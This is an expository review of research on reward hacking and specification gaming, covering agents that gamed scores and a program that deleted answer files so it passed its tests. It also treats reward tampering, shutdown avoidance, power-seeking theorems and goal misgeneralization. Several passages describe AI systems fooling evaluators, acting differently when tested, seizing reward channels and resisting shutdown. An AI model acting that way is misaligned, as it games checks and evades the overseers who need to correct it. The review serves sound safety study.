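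The clearest passage is a footnote in *Concrete Problems* about hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates work to sub-agents and rewards them for completing it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's "real goals", much as the top-level agent may not serve its human designers' goals. They called this an intriguing analogy but did not pursue it.

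## What specification gaming examples show about motives

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of about thirty cases in which a program had scored well without doing what its designers wanted. She called this *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Unlike the imaginary agents in the arguments about AIXI and the delusion box, these programs were real. Their behaviour seemed to confirm the older picture of a machine that wants reward, but whether it does depends on how each program came to behave that way.

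### A boat, some falling towers and a hand

Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained by reinforcement learning with those points as its reward. They assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

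Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as badly designed reward shaping. The points were not potential-based, so they changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles, much like the bonus that made the simulated bicycle circle its starting point.

Similar things happen without reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm makes randomly altered copies of a design or program and breeds from those that do best on a *fitness function*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about such algorithms, chosen from 90 submitted by researchers in the field. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, measuring fitness as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds of life. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

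Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were static towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It toppled head first and swung its foot into the air, scoring nearly ten times better than before.

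GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scored each candidate fix by the number of tests it passed. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test program then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores.

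The robot hand example comes from the same work on human preferences as the backflipping robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges estimate depth.

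### From a list to an argument about risk

Krakovna's list had grown to about 60 examples by 2020, and she used it partly for outreach. People who heard of a single case tended to reply that the designers could simply close that loophole, but she found this reply was harder to maintain when there were fifty cases. She left out results that were merely surprising, so the list can't be used to estimate how often training goes wrong.

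The list and its examples became standard evidence in writing about catastrophic risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the boat to illustrate "proxy gaming", which it suggests is one way people might lose control of an AI agent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which counts more than 70 examples on the list, finds strong evidence that AI systems will game their specifications to some degree. It adds that no known case had been catastrophic and that it was unclear whether the problem could become severe enough to threaten human existence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise describes the typical result as benign but unintended.

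Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem will probably get harder as systems improve. A strong algorithm may find an intricate flaw in a reward function that a weaker one would miss, so a slightly wrong specification can do more damage when the algorithm is stronger. This argument doesn't depend on what the trained system wants, and the examples support it well.

They also warn that a very advanced system could hijack the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. The examples give much less support to this prediction. A boat that hits targets earns its points by the rules of the game. When the list had about fifty entries, Krakovna wrote that it contained no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available. The deleted answer files come close, but no agent deleted them to raise its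 score.

Other writers move more abruptly from describing specification gaming to saying what the system wants. OpenAI's account of the boat describes the agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". Under the heading of specification gaming, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation alongside a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Olds had tested whether his rats were pursuing the electrical current, but nobody had run a comparable test on the boat agent.

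### A definition with no agent in it

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, the broader term that *Concrete Problems* had used for both gaming and tampering. They start from two reward functions, which we can think of as the one the designers wrote and the one they should have written. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

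$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, a change of policy can improve one return while making the other worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. If the designers reward only the attic, the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values those results at 1 and 2. The designers' and owner's reward functions are therefore a hackable pair. If the designers reward the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more reward is worth less to the owner.

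Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes every way of assigning probabilities to actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The definition describes a relation between two ways of scoring policies and doesn't refer to a training process or to what a trained system is trying to do. CoastRunners satisfied the definition before OpenAI trained anything on it, since circling in the lagoon scores more points than a normal race but is a worse way to race. The definition also counts pairs of policies even if no training run would lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so would help make a dishwashing reward hackable. They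 stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### What did the optimizing

We can't infer motives from these cases without knowing what process searched for the high score. In Sims's experiment, that process was selection among random variants. The creatures had small neural networks that moved their joints, but the fitness score went to the program that chose which creatures to breed, so a tower that fell over was not trying to maximize its average speed.

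Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria's test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. When he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks "foresight and intentionality", and these programs knew nothing about Ofria or his test.

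The Tetris program did look ahead. Tom Murphy, who presented it in 2013, had it analyze a recording of a person playing to find which numbers in the computer's memory tended to go up. It then simulated sequences of button presses and chose those that raised the numbers. When every continuation led to defeat, it paused the game and left it that way. Like AIXI, it pursued a predicted score because its author wrote that rule into it, so its behavior doesn't show what a network will pursue after training.

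The boat and the robot hand had learned policies, so only they could bear on what a trained network wants.

### A habit, a target or a score

The boat agent's exploit does not by itself show that the agent seeks reward, because training could have strengthened a behaviour that happened to score. Early in training, a policy steers more or less at random. Sometimes it enters the lagoon and hits a target, and the update makes whatever it did there more likely. Tighter and better-timed circles earn more, so later updates reinforce them over looser ones. This process can produce precise behaviour without the policy ever representing the score or preferring a higher one.

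The same explanation applies to the hand. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which is a fair description of the effect. Scenes in which the hand seemed to hold the object earned a high predicted reward, so the updates strengthened the movements that produced those scenes. The policy could have learned these movements without representing a person watching.

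Both explanations predict the behaviour that OpenAI reported, so that behaviour can't decide between them. An experimenter would have to separate the reward from the behaviour that used to earn it. Suppose we freeze the boat's weights, so that nothing it does from now on can retrain it, and then change the game in two ways. Suppose also that the agent has some way of finding out where the points now come from. Its response depends on what training left in the policy:

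| What the policy learned | Targets moved out of the lagoon, still worth points | Targets left in the lagoon, points only for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of circling there | Circles in an empty lagoon | Circles |
| An aim of hitting targets | Follows the targets | Circles |
| An aim of getting reward | Follows the targets | Finishes the race |

An agent that aims at reward and one that aims at targets would behave differently only under the change in the last column. In that version of the game, only the agent that aims at reward would race as OpenAI originally hoped.

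Specification gaming can therefore occur without the pursuit of reward for its own sake, and vice versa. An agent that circles out of habit games the score without caring about it. An agent that cared only about reward would do honest work whenever that brought the most reward and it could not tamper with how the reward was counted.

The test requires an agent that can learn how its reward works. Few of the agents on Krakovna's early list could do that, but a language model can read about its own grading. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes recent cheating by language models as looking "deliberate and premeditated". But Turner had replied to similar reports in 2025 that cheating on a test is still specification gaming.

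### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

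The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that always moves right and sometimes jumps got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. They think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come from being better at staying alive. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own remedy and scored the levels differently from Langosco and colleagues,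 but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication in which the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

The coin was the only source of reward in the game, and an agent that knew this and wanted reward would not have run past it. Langosco and colleagues also have some evidence against the possibility that the agent wanted reward and mistakenly expected to find it at the right-hand end. PPO trains a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been heading for the place where the critic's estimates were highest, it should have stopped there or turned back. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

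This also counts against Bostrom's approach of inferring a reinforcement learner's final goal from its value estimates. Here the value estimates pointed to one place, but the policy they had helped train went past it.

The CoinRun network saw one image of the game at a time and had no memory, so it could not detect whether a reward had arrived or work out where rewards came from. The experiment refutes the claim that every reinforcement learner seeks reward by definition, but it provides little evidence about a network that understands how people are training it.

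Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Collecting keys had been useful only as a means of opening chests, but it had come to guide the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be worse than incompetence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

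The reward in CoinRun was already right, so correcting it would not have helped. Designers can catch a gaming agent by watching what it does during training, because it games the reward they wrote while scoring highly on it, but the CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted throughout training and scored poorly only afterwards. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and in the 2022 replication, scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. To make either change, designers have to suspect beforehand that the agent might learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Its training scores would not have revealed this, because both policies collect every coin that is at the end of a level.

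## Theorems about optimal policies, 2019 to 2023

To predict that the CoinRun agent would run past its coin, researchers would have needed more than the reward function. They would have needed a theory of training that predicts which policy a given network will learn from given experiences, and no such theory exists for large networks. Optimal policies are much easier to study because they depend only on the environment, the reward function and the discount factor. Proofs about them can ignore the network, its starting weights and the order of its training levels. Between 2019 and 2023, several researchers studied optimal policies to turn informal arguments about dangerous AI into theorems, or at least into arguments with explicit assumptions.

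One of these arguments, made by Omohundro and Bostrom, was that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that people who fear this are attributing to machines a drive for dominance that evolution gave to animals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, addressed the dispute without appealing to psychology. They treated optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and left extending the results to learned policies for future work.

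### One room against three

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, with each reward function representing a goal. If *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the highest expected return available from a situation *s* under the reward function *R*, the power of *s* is an average over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

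Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, power does too.

Suppose the office robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a storeroom that it can never leave. The right door leads to a landing with three more rooms, and the robot can enter any one of them but must then stay there. Each of the four rooms has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so any reward it collects on the way doesn't matter.

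The storeroom has a power of 0.5, the average of one uniform draw. From the landing, the robot can pick the best of three rooms. The best of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the landing has a power of 0.75. The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any room, so the right door is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

The landing's power and the share of reward functions for which the right door is optimal are different quantities, although both equal three quarters here. If the left door led to a choice of two rooms, the right door would be optimal for three fifths of reward functions, but the landing's power would still be 0.75, and the power on the left would be 0.67.

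The theorem doesn't depend on uniform draws. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest reward in the storeroom, and 18 put it behind the right door. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, comparing how many rearrangements of a reward function favour each option. Their general result requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of states can turn every course of action available on the left into one available on the right. Whenever a reward function favours the left, the swapped version favours the right, so at least as many rearrangements favour the right as the left.

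Designers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues infer that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can turn towards it and reach one "game over" screen, or turn away and keep thousands of possible futures. Turning away is optimal for most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ones unrelated to the usual score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that give weight to the distant future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

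However, the definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, the first of two actions leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

Power, as defined by what optimal policies can achieve, also overstates what a learner can do. Some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but that does not give you the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. It easily finds both end states on the left, but two of the three on the right require a single exact action that it will almost certainly never try. Counting the end states an optimal policy can reach favors the right, even though the learner has more usable options on the left.

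The theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems also do not assume that an agent wants reward. Reward is a fixed function of the state, so the agent has no reward signal to tamper with, and the results do not bear directly on wireheading.

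### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, returned to the case where people send an agent its reward. They analysed an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

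In their main example, the designers have a perfect measure of success, a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that two hypotheses fit this agent's experience equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records.

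The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the sheet shows 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 0.9, then the distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, is false. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control the camera's input.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent considers the proximal hypothesis unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the test takes one step that earns nothing. If the proximal hypothesis is true and tampering is free, the agent can earn 1 at each of the remaining 999 steps. If it is false, the agent goes back to work and has lost 0.6. Testing pays if the probability *p* of the proximal hypothesis satisfies

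$$999p + 599.4(1-p) > 600$$

which holds when *p* is above about 0.15%. With only five steps left, *p* would have to exceed 37.5%.

Designers might try pressing a second button whenever a reward should not count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis would only need to be amended so that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the second button. He allows that enough such complications might make the hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to consider, and would like people to investigate that.

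In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that tampering could lead to catastrophe because the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference all threaten the camera, and more energy can always reduce the danger a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't simply alter its own code, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to its maximum would not stop people from shutting the agent down the next day, so it would also need to secure its position. His answer resembles Ring and Orseau's conclusion that an agent with a delusion box may behave like one that values survival. Cohen's argument depends on the agent giving weight to small improvements in the odds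 of reward in the far future, so a steep discount on future reward would remove most of the motive to secure its position.

### Six assumptions and a premise

Cohen and colleagues list the assumptions they rely on, which makes it possible to ask where a trained network might differ from their agent.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How a trained network might fail it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | It acts on habits, or pursues a learned goal without considering reward |
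| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | It does not plan, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis | Training has left it with such a bias |
| Experiments that separate the hypotheses are cheap | It cannot reach the camera, or expects people to react badly |
| Gaining secure control of the reward is possible | Its actions are too limited |
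| It can beat people who try to stop it | People, perhaps with other machines, can contain it |

Cohen thinks a chess program would not satisfy the third assumption. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates simulated games, so the program would make no effort to test the second. It would also struggle to run an experiment using only chess moves. He thinks the assumption is much more likely to hold for a system whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

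The assumptions about hypotheses and planning matter most here, because they presuppose that the agent chooses actions for the sake of reward. Cohen does argue that training would produce such an agent. He imagines an agent that plays each of many video games 50 times before moving on to the next. To do well, it must guess early in each game what earns reward, test its guesses and then exploit the best one. A training process that selected for success would therefore produce policies that reason about reward, even if nobody designed them to.

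This argument works well for agents that observe their rewards and must use them to discover new tasks. It is weaker for a network that gets its instructions in some other form, which could become very good at working out what people want done without treating reward as evidence of anything. The CoinRun agent, which has no memory and doesn't observe its rewards, also doesn't meet the assumptions. The argument also doesn't establish whether a network that tracks reward to identify its task would still pursue reward when reward no longer matched the task.

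Some designs deliberately break the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss several and have concerns about all of them: myopia, imitating people, risk aversion, learning a person's goals from their behaviour, and quantilization, which picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best.

Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter had earlier described a myopic agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). A person sits with the computer in a sealed room, opening the door ends the episode, and the agent counts only the reward it receives before then. Once it understands this arrangement, it has nothing to gain from influencing events outside the room. It sometimes lets the person choose the actions so that it can learn from them, but the probability of this falls towards zero. With probability 1, its expected reward falls short of what the person's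 policy would earn by more than any given margin only finitely many times. The agent is only asymptotically unambitious because, before it has learned how the room works, it might still believe that outside events affect its reward. Even after it learns this, it still has a motive to manipulate the person in the room.

### From "reward is enough" to regulation

While safety researchers were studying the dangers of maximizing reward, some leading reinforcement learning researchers proposed it as the route to general intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis and hypothesized that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. A squirrel that has to get enough food, for example, needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels.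 On this view, researchers need not specify each ability separately, because a good enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire them all by pursuing a single reward.

Silver and colleagues offered this as a conjecture and did not guarantee how much experience a learner would need. The hypothesis concerns what abilities are good for, so it could be true even if the resulting agent did not have reward as its goal. A squirrel's memory may exist because it helped squirrels get food, but a squirrel burying a nut need not be thinking about its future reward. Someone who accepts the hypothesis and also believes that optimal agents seize their reward could easily conclude that such a learner would be dangerous, but only if they also assume it would be close to optimal or motivated by reward.

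Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, brought the reward-maximizer argument into a wider public debate. One danger he described in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) was a system that hacks the computer issuing its rewards and then has reason to stop people from undoing the change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Cohen and others, treats reward tampering as expected behaviour for a sufficiently capable reward maximizer. Its case against building autonomous agents also rests on goal misgeneralization and the risks of imitating people. It proposes instead a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world.

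The argument also led to proposals for regulation. Cohen and Hutter's article for The Decoder had suggested a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), published in *Science*, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argued that tests could not show such an agent to be safe, because it might recognize a test and behave well, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real chance to take control.

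This proposal concerns systems designed to prefer whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period. As with AIXI, their motive follows from their design. The disputed cases are networks that learned to plan through training on reward. For these, a regulator would have to find out which goal, if any, the plans serve.

### Counting sheep

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the use of such theorems as evidence that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the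 law.

He first applies this to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and tries to maximize the total of the regions' utilities. If no change to a region could alter the agent's utility by more than *c*, the agent will strip that region of resources whenever doing so gains more than *c* elsewhere. This threatens people who live in a region the agent hardly values. But the designers choose how much weight each region gets, and if they give the human region a large weight, the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources into it.

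Thorstad objects to what Turner and colleagues count. Suppose we replace the storeroom in the earlier example with nine connected rooms in which the robot does nothing but count sheep. Nine of the twelve final rooms are now on the left, so by the same reasoning, three quarters of reward functions favour going left and staying there. Thorstad calls his version of this the Dreamland Problem. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that all the sheep-counting rooms are equivalent, we cannot predict its behaviour by counting states. If it would go left and stay there, designers could easily keep it harmless by adding such rooms.

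States that an agent cannot leave and rearranged rewards are also an odd basis for predicting the behaviour of an agent whose goal is already fixed. An agent choosing between helping an old lady, insulting her, mugging her and murdering her has more bad options than good ones, but Thorstad points out that this gives no reason to expect a decent agent to choose a bad one.

Given these objections, "most reward functions" cannot be read as a probability about real machines. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that designers try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice. They added that it may still be hard to find a reward that does not favour harmful power-seeking. The objections are weaker against conclusions about a particular goal. If a robot plans to fill a bin and can do so only while it is running, it has a reason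 to avoid shutdown, however we count the states in which it could be off. As Thorstad insists, this does not settle how far the robot would go to avoid shutdown.

### Reaching for trained agents

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to remove the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They considered any procedure that designers can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. In the example with one room against three, the count is still 18 to 6 if swapping the rewards of two rooms also swaps how often the procedure sends the robot to each. This holds even for a robot that always goes to the room with the lowest reward, so the result does not depend on maximization.

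But training has to respond to the swaps. If the robot never opens the right door during training, changing the rewards behind it will have no effect. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced training might give agents internal goals and that different reward settings would produce different goals. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond their formal results and needs a separate argument.

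Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár supplied part of a theory of training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it later faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on. Unlike the original theorems, this result allows for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose training rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". But it still assumes that training produces a goal, and how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown depends on the probability of each compatible goal, which can't be determined without a fuller theory of training.

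None of these extensions requires the learned goal to be reward. A robot whose goal is to get trash into the bin may resist shutdown for the same reason as one whose goal is to have its reward button pressed, so evidence against reward-seeking doesn't refute the power-seeking argument.

Turner later objected to people citing his theorems as evidence about real systems, because the theorems describe optimal policies, which training may not find. His 2022 essay on reward makes a related point about proofs that learning algorithms converge.

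### When the optimal policy is informative

Results about optimal policies apply most directly to agents that choose actions by computing expected reward. AIXI does this by definition. A program that searches through a known game and always takes the move with the best estimated result does it approximately, and the optimal policy is a fair guide to its moves when the search is deep and the estimates are accurate. The robot at the two doors would go right if it had a map of the building and a list of the rewards, even if it had never opened either door.

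Theorems about optimal policies can also be informative when a problem is small enough for training to come close to the optimum and the training covers the situations of interest. Experimenters can check how close training came by comparing the trained policy's return with the best possible return.

For other networks, the optimal policy is more useful for checking the reward function than for predicting what the agent will do. If the policy with the highest return seizes the camera, the designers have written a reward that ranks seizing the camera above honest work, and any improvement in their training algorithm might bring the network closer to that policy. This gives them a reason to change the reward or put the camera out of reach even before they know what goal the network has learned. A harmless optimal policy is less reassuring, because a trained agent may not follow it. The optimal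 policy in CoinRun always collects the coin, but trained agents can learn to run past it.

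## The argument that reward shapes an agent and is not its goal

Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking had set aside the question of what training produces, but he took it up in July 2022. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that pursue reward, though parts of the argument were older. Turner had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory and admitted that he had believed the opposite.

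### Doubts before 2022

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and a LessWrong post titled *Google may be trying to take over the world* started an argument about what goals such a company's AI systems would have. One commenter claimed it was mathematically proven that neural networks trained by reinforcement are reward maximizers. Another replied that this confused the simple algorithm that adjusts a network's weights with the possibly very intelligent network that results. The second commenter argued that the network would not want to press its reward button unless it wanted exactly the changes that pressing it would cause, but made an exception for AIXI. This is close to what Turner wrote eight years later, but it took up only a few replies in a long thread, and nobody there worked out what an update does to a network.

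*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, was much more systematic. They considered trained networks that themselves search for good actions according to some internal objective, and argued that this objective could differ from the one used in training. They also described a network that understands its training and scores well so that training won't change its real objective. This showed that high reward doesn't reveal an agent's goal. But they still treated reward as a goal that training tries to give the agent and may fail to instill.

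Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, put the distinction more simply the same year in a post called *Utility ≠ Reward*, writing that reward optimizes the agent but the agent need not be optimizing for reward. Eric Drexler, also in 2019, wrote that in systems that learn many tasks, rewards are signals that guide training, not something of value to the agent. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, remarked that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk as if RL agents make plans" to maximize future reward. Turner thought this description too charitable because in many cases the experts believed that agents do make such plans.

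Turner went further than these writers, who had said that a trained agent's goal *might* not be reward. He said it probably would not be, and he also denied that a reward function should be read as stating a goal at all. Van Merwijk objected in the essay's comments that this second claim changed only the vocabulary. Someone who calls reward an objective, but adds that it acts only by reinforcing what the network already computes, expects the same behaviour as someone who refuses to call it an objective. Van Merwijk was right about that, and Hubinger pointed out that with something like AIXI a designer could directly build a maximizer of the reward function. Turner answered that calling reward an objective was still harmful, because he kept having to correct people who accepted the distinction in general but forgot it when they predicted what a particular agent would do.

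### Pizza and the cognition-updater

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that chooses reward over finishing the task. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward or searching for ways to get it. The definition excludes an agent that likes reward a little but usually does its work anyway.

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Those thoughts might be that the pizza shop is nearby, that seeing friends will be fun, and that a slice close to the mouth is for biting. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not to seek reward itself. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts that an agent could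 become a reward optimizer in this way, but only if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

Turner then suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". He imagines a robot that has learned to put trash in a bin because a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever it does so. The robot later finds out that if it presses the button itself, it will become more likely to press it again. Turner asks why a robot whose past updates have all strengthened thoughts about trash would want that.

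Renaming reward helps correct the belief that agents want it by definition, but is less useful for predicting what an agent will want. People still want money when it is called printed paper. Whether the robot wants its reward button pressed depends on what its training updates have strengthened, not on what the button is called.

Turner makes two main claims. First, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". Second, reward is not a kind of utility, because it changes an agent rather than ranking outcomes. The older results on reward shaping and on adding a constant to every reward support the second claim, which holds for any algorithm that uses reward to calculate updates. The first may depend on the algorithm, as Turner said at the time. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient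 methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan.

### One update

A single REINFORCE update shows what Turner means. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. It keeps a number for each, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_b}}$$

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy happens to pick *a* and the reward is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the logits change by

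$$\Delta z_a = 0.1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) = +0.05, \qquad \Delta z_b = 0.1 \times 1 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.05$$

and the probability of *a* rises to about 0.525. A reward of 10 would have raised it to about 0.73, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475.

The policy never receives the reward, which only scales the update. In a real network the logits depend on millions of weights, and the update moves each weight according to how much it affected the probability of the chosen action. If features that detect trash raised the probability of closing the gripper, they gain influence. A feature that represents reward gains influence only if it exists in the network and helped produce the action.

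The first version of Turner's essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Because an update can also create new computations, he changed this in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The new computations might include a concern for reward that the network did not have before, though Turner still thinks training can more easily extend what a network already does.

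### What else selection selects

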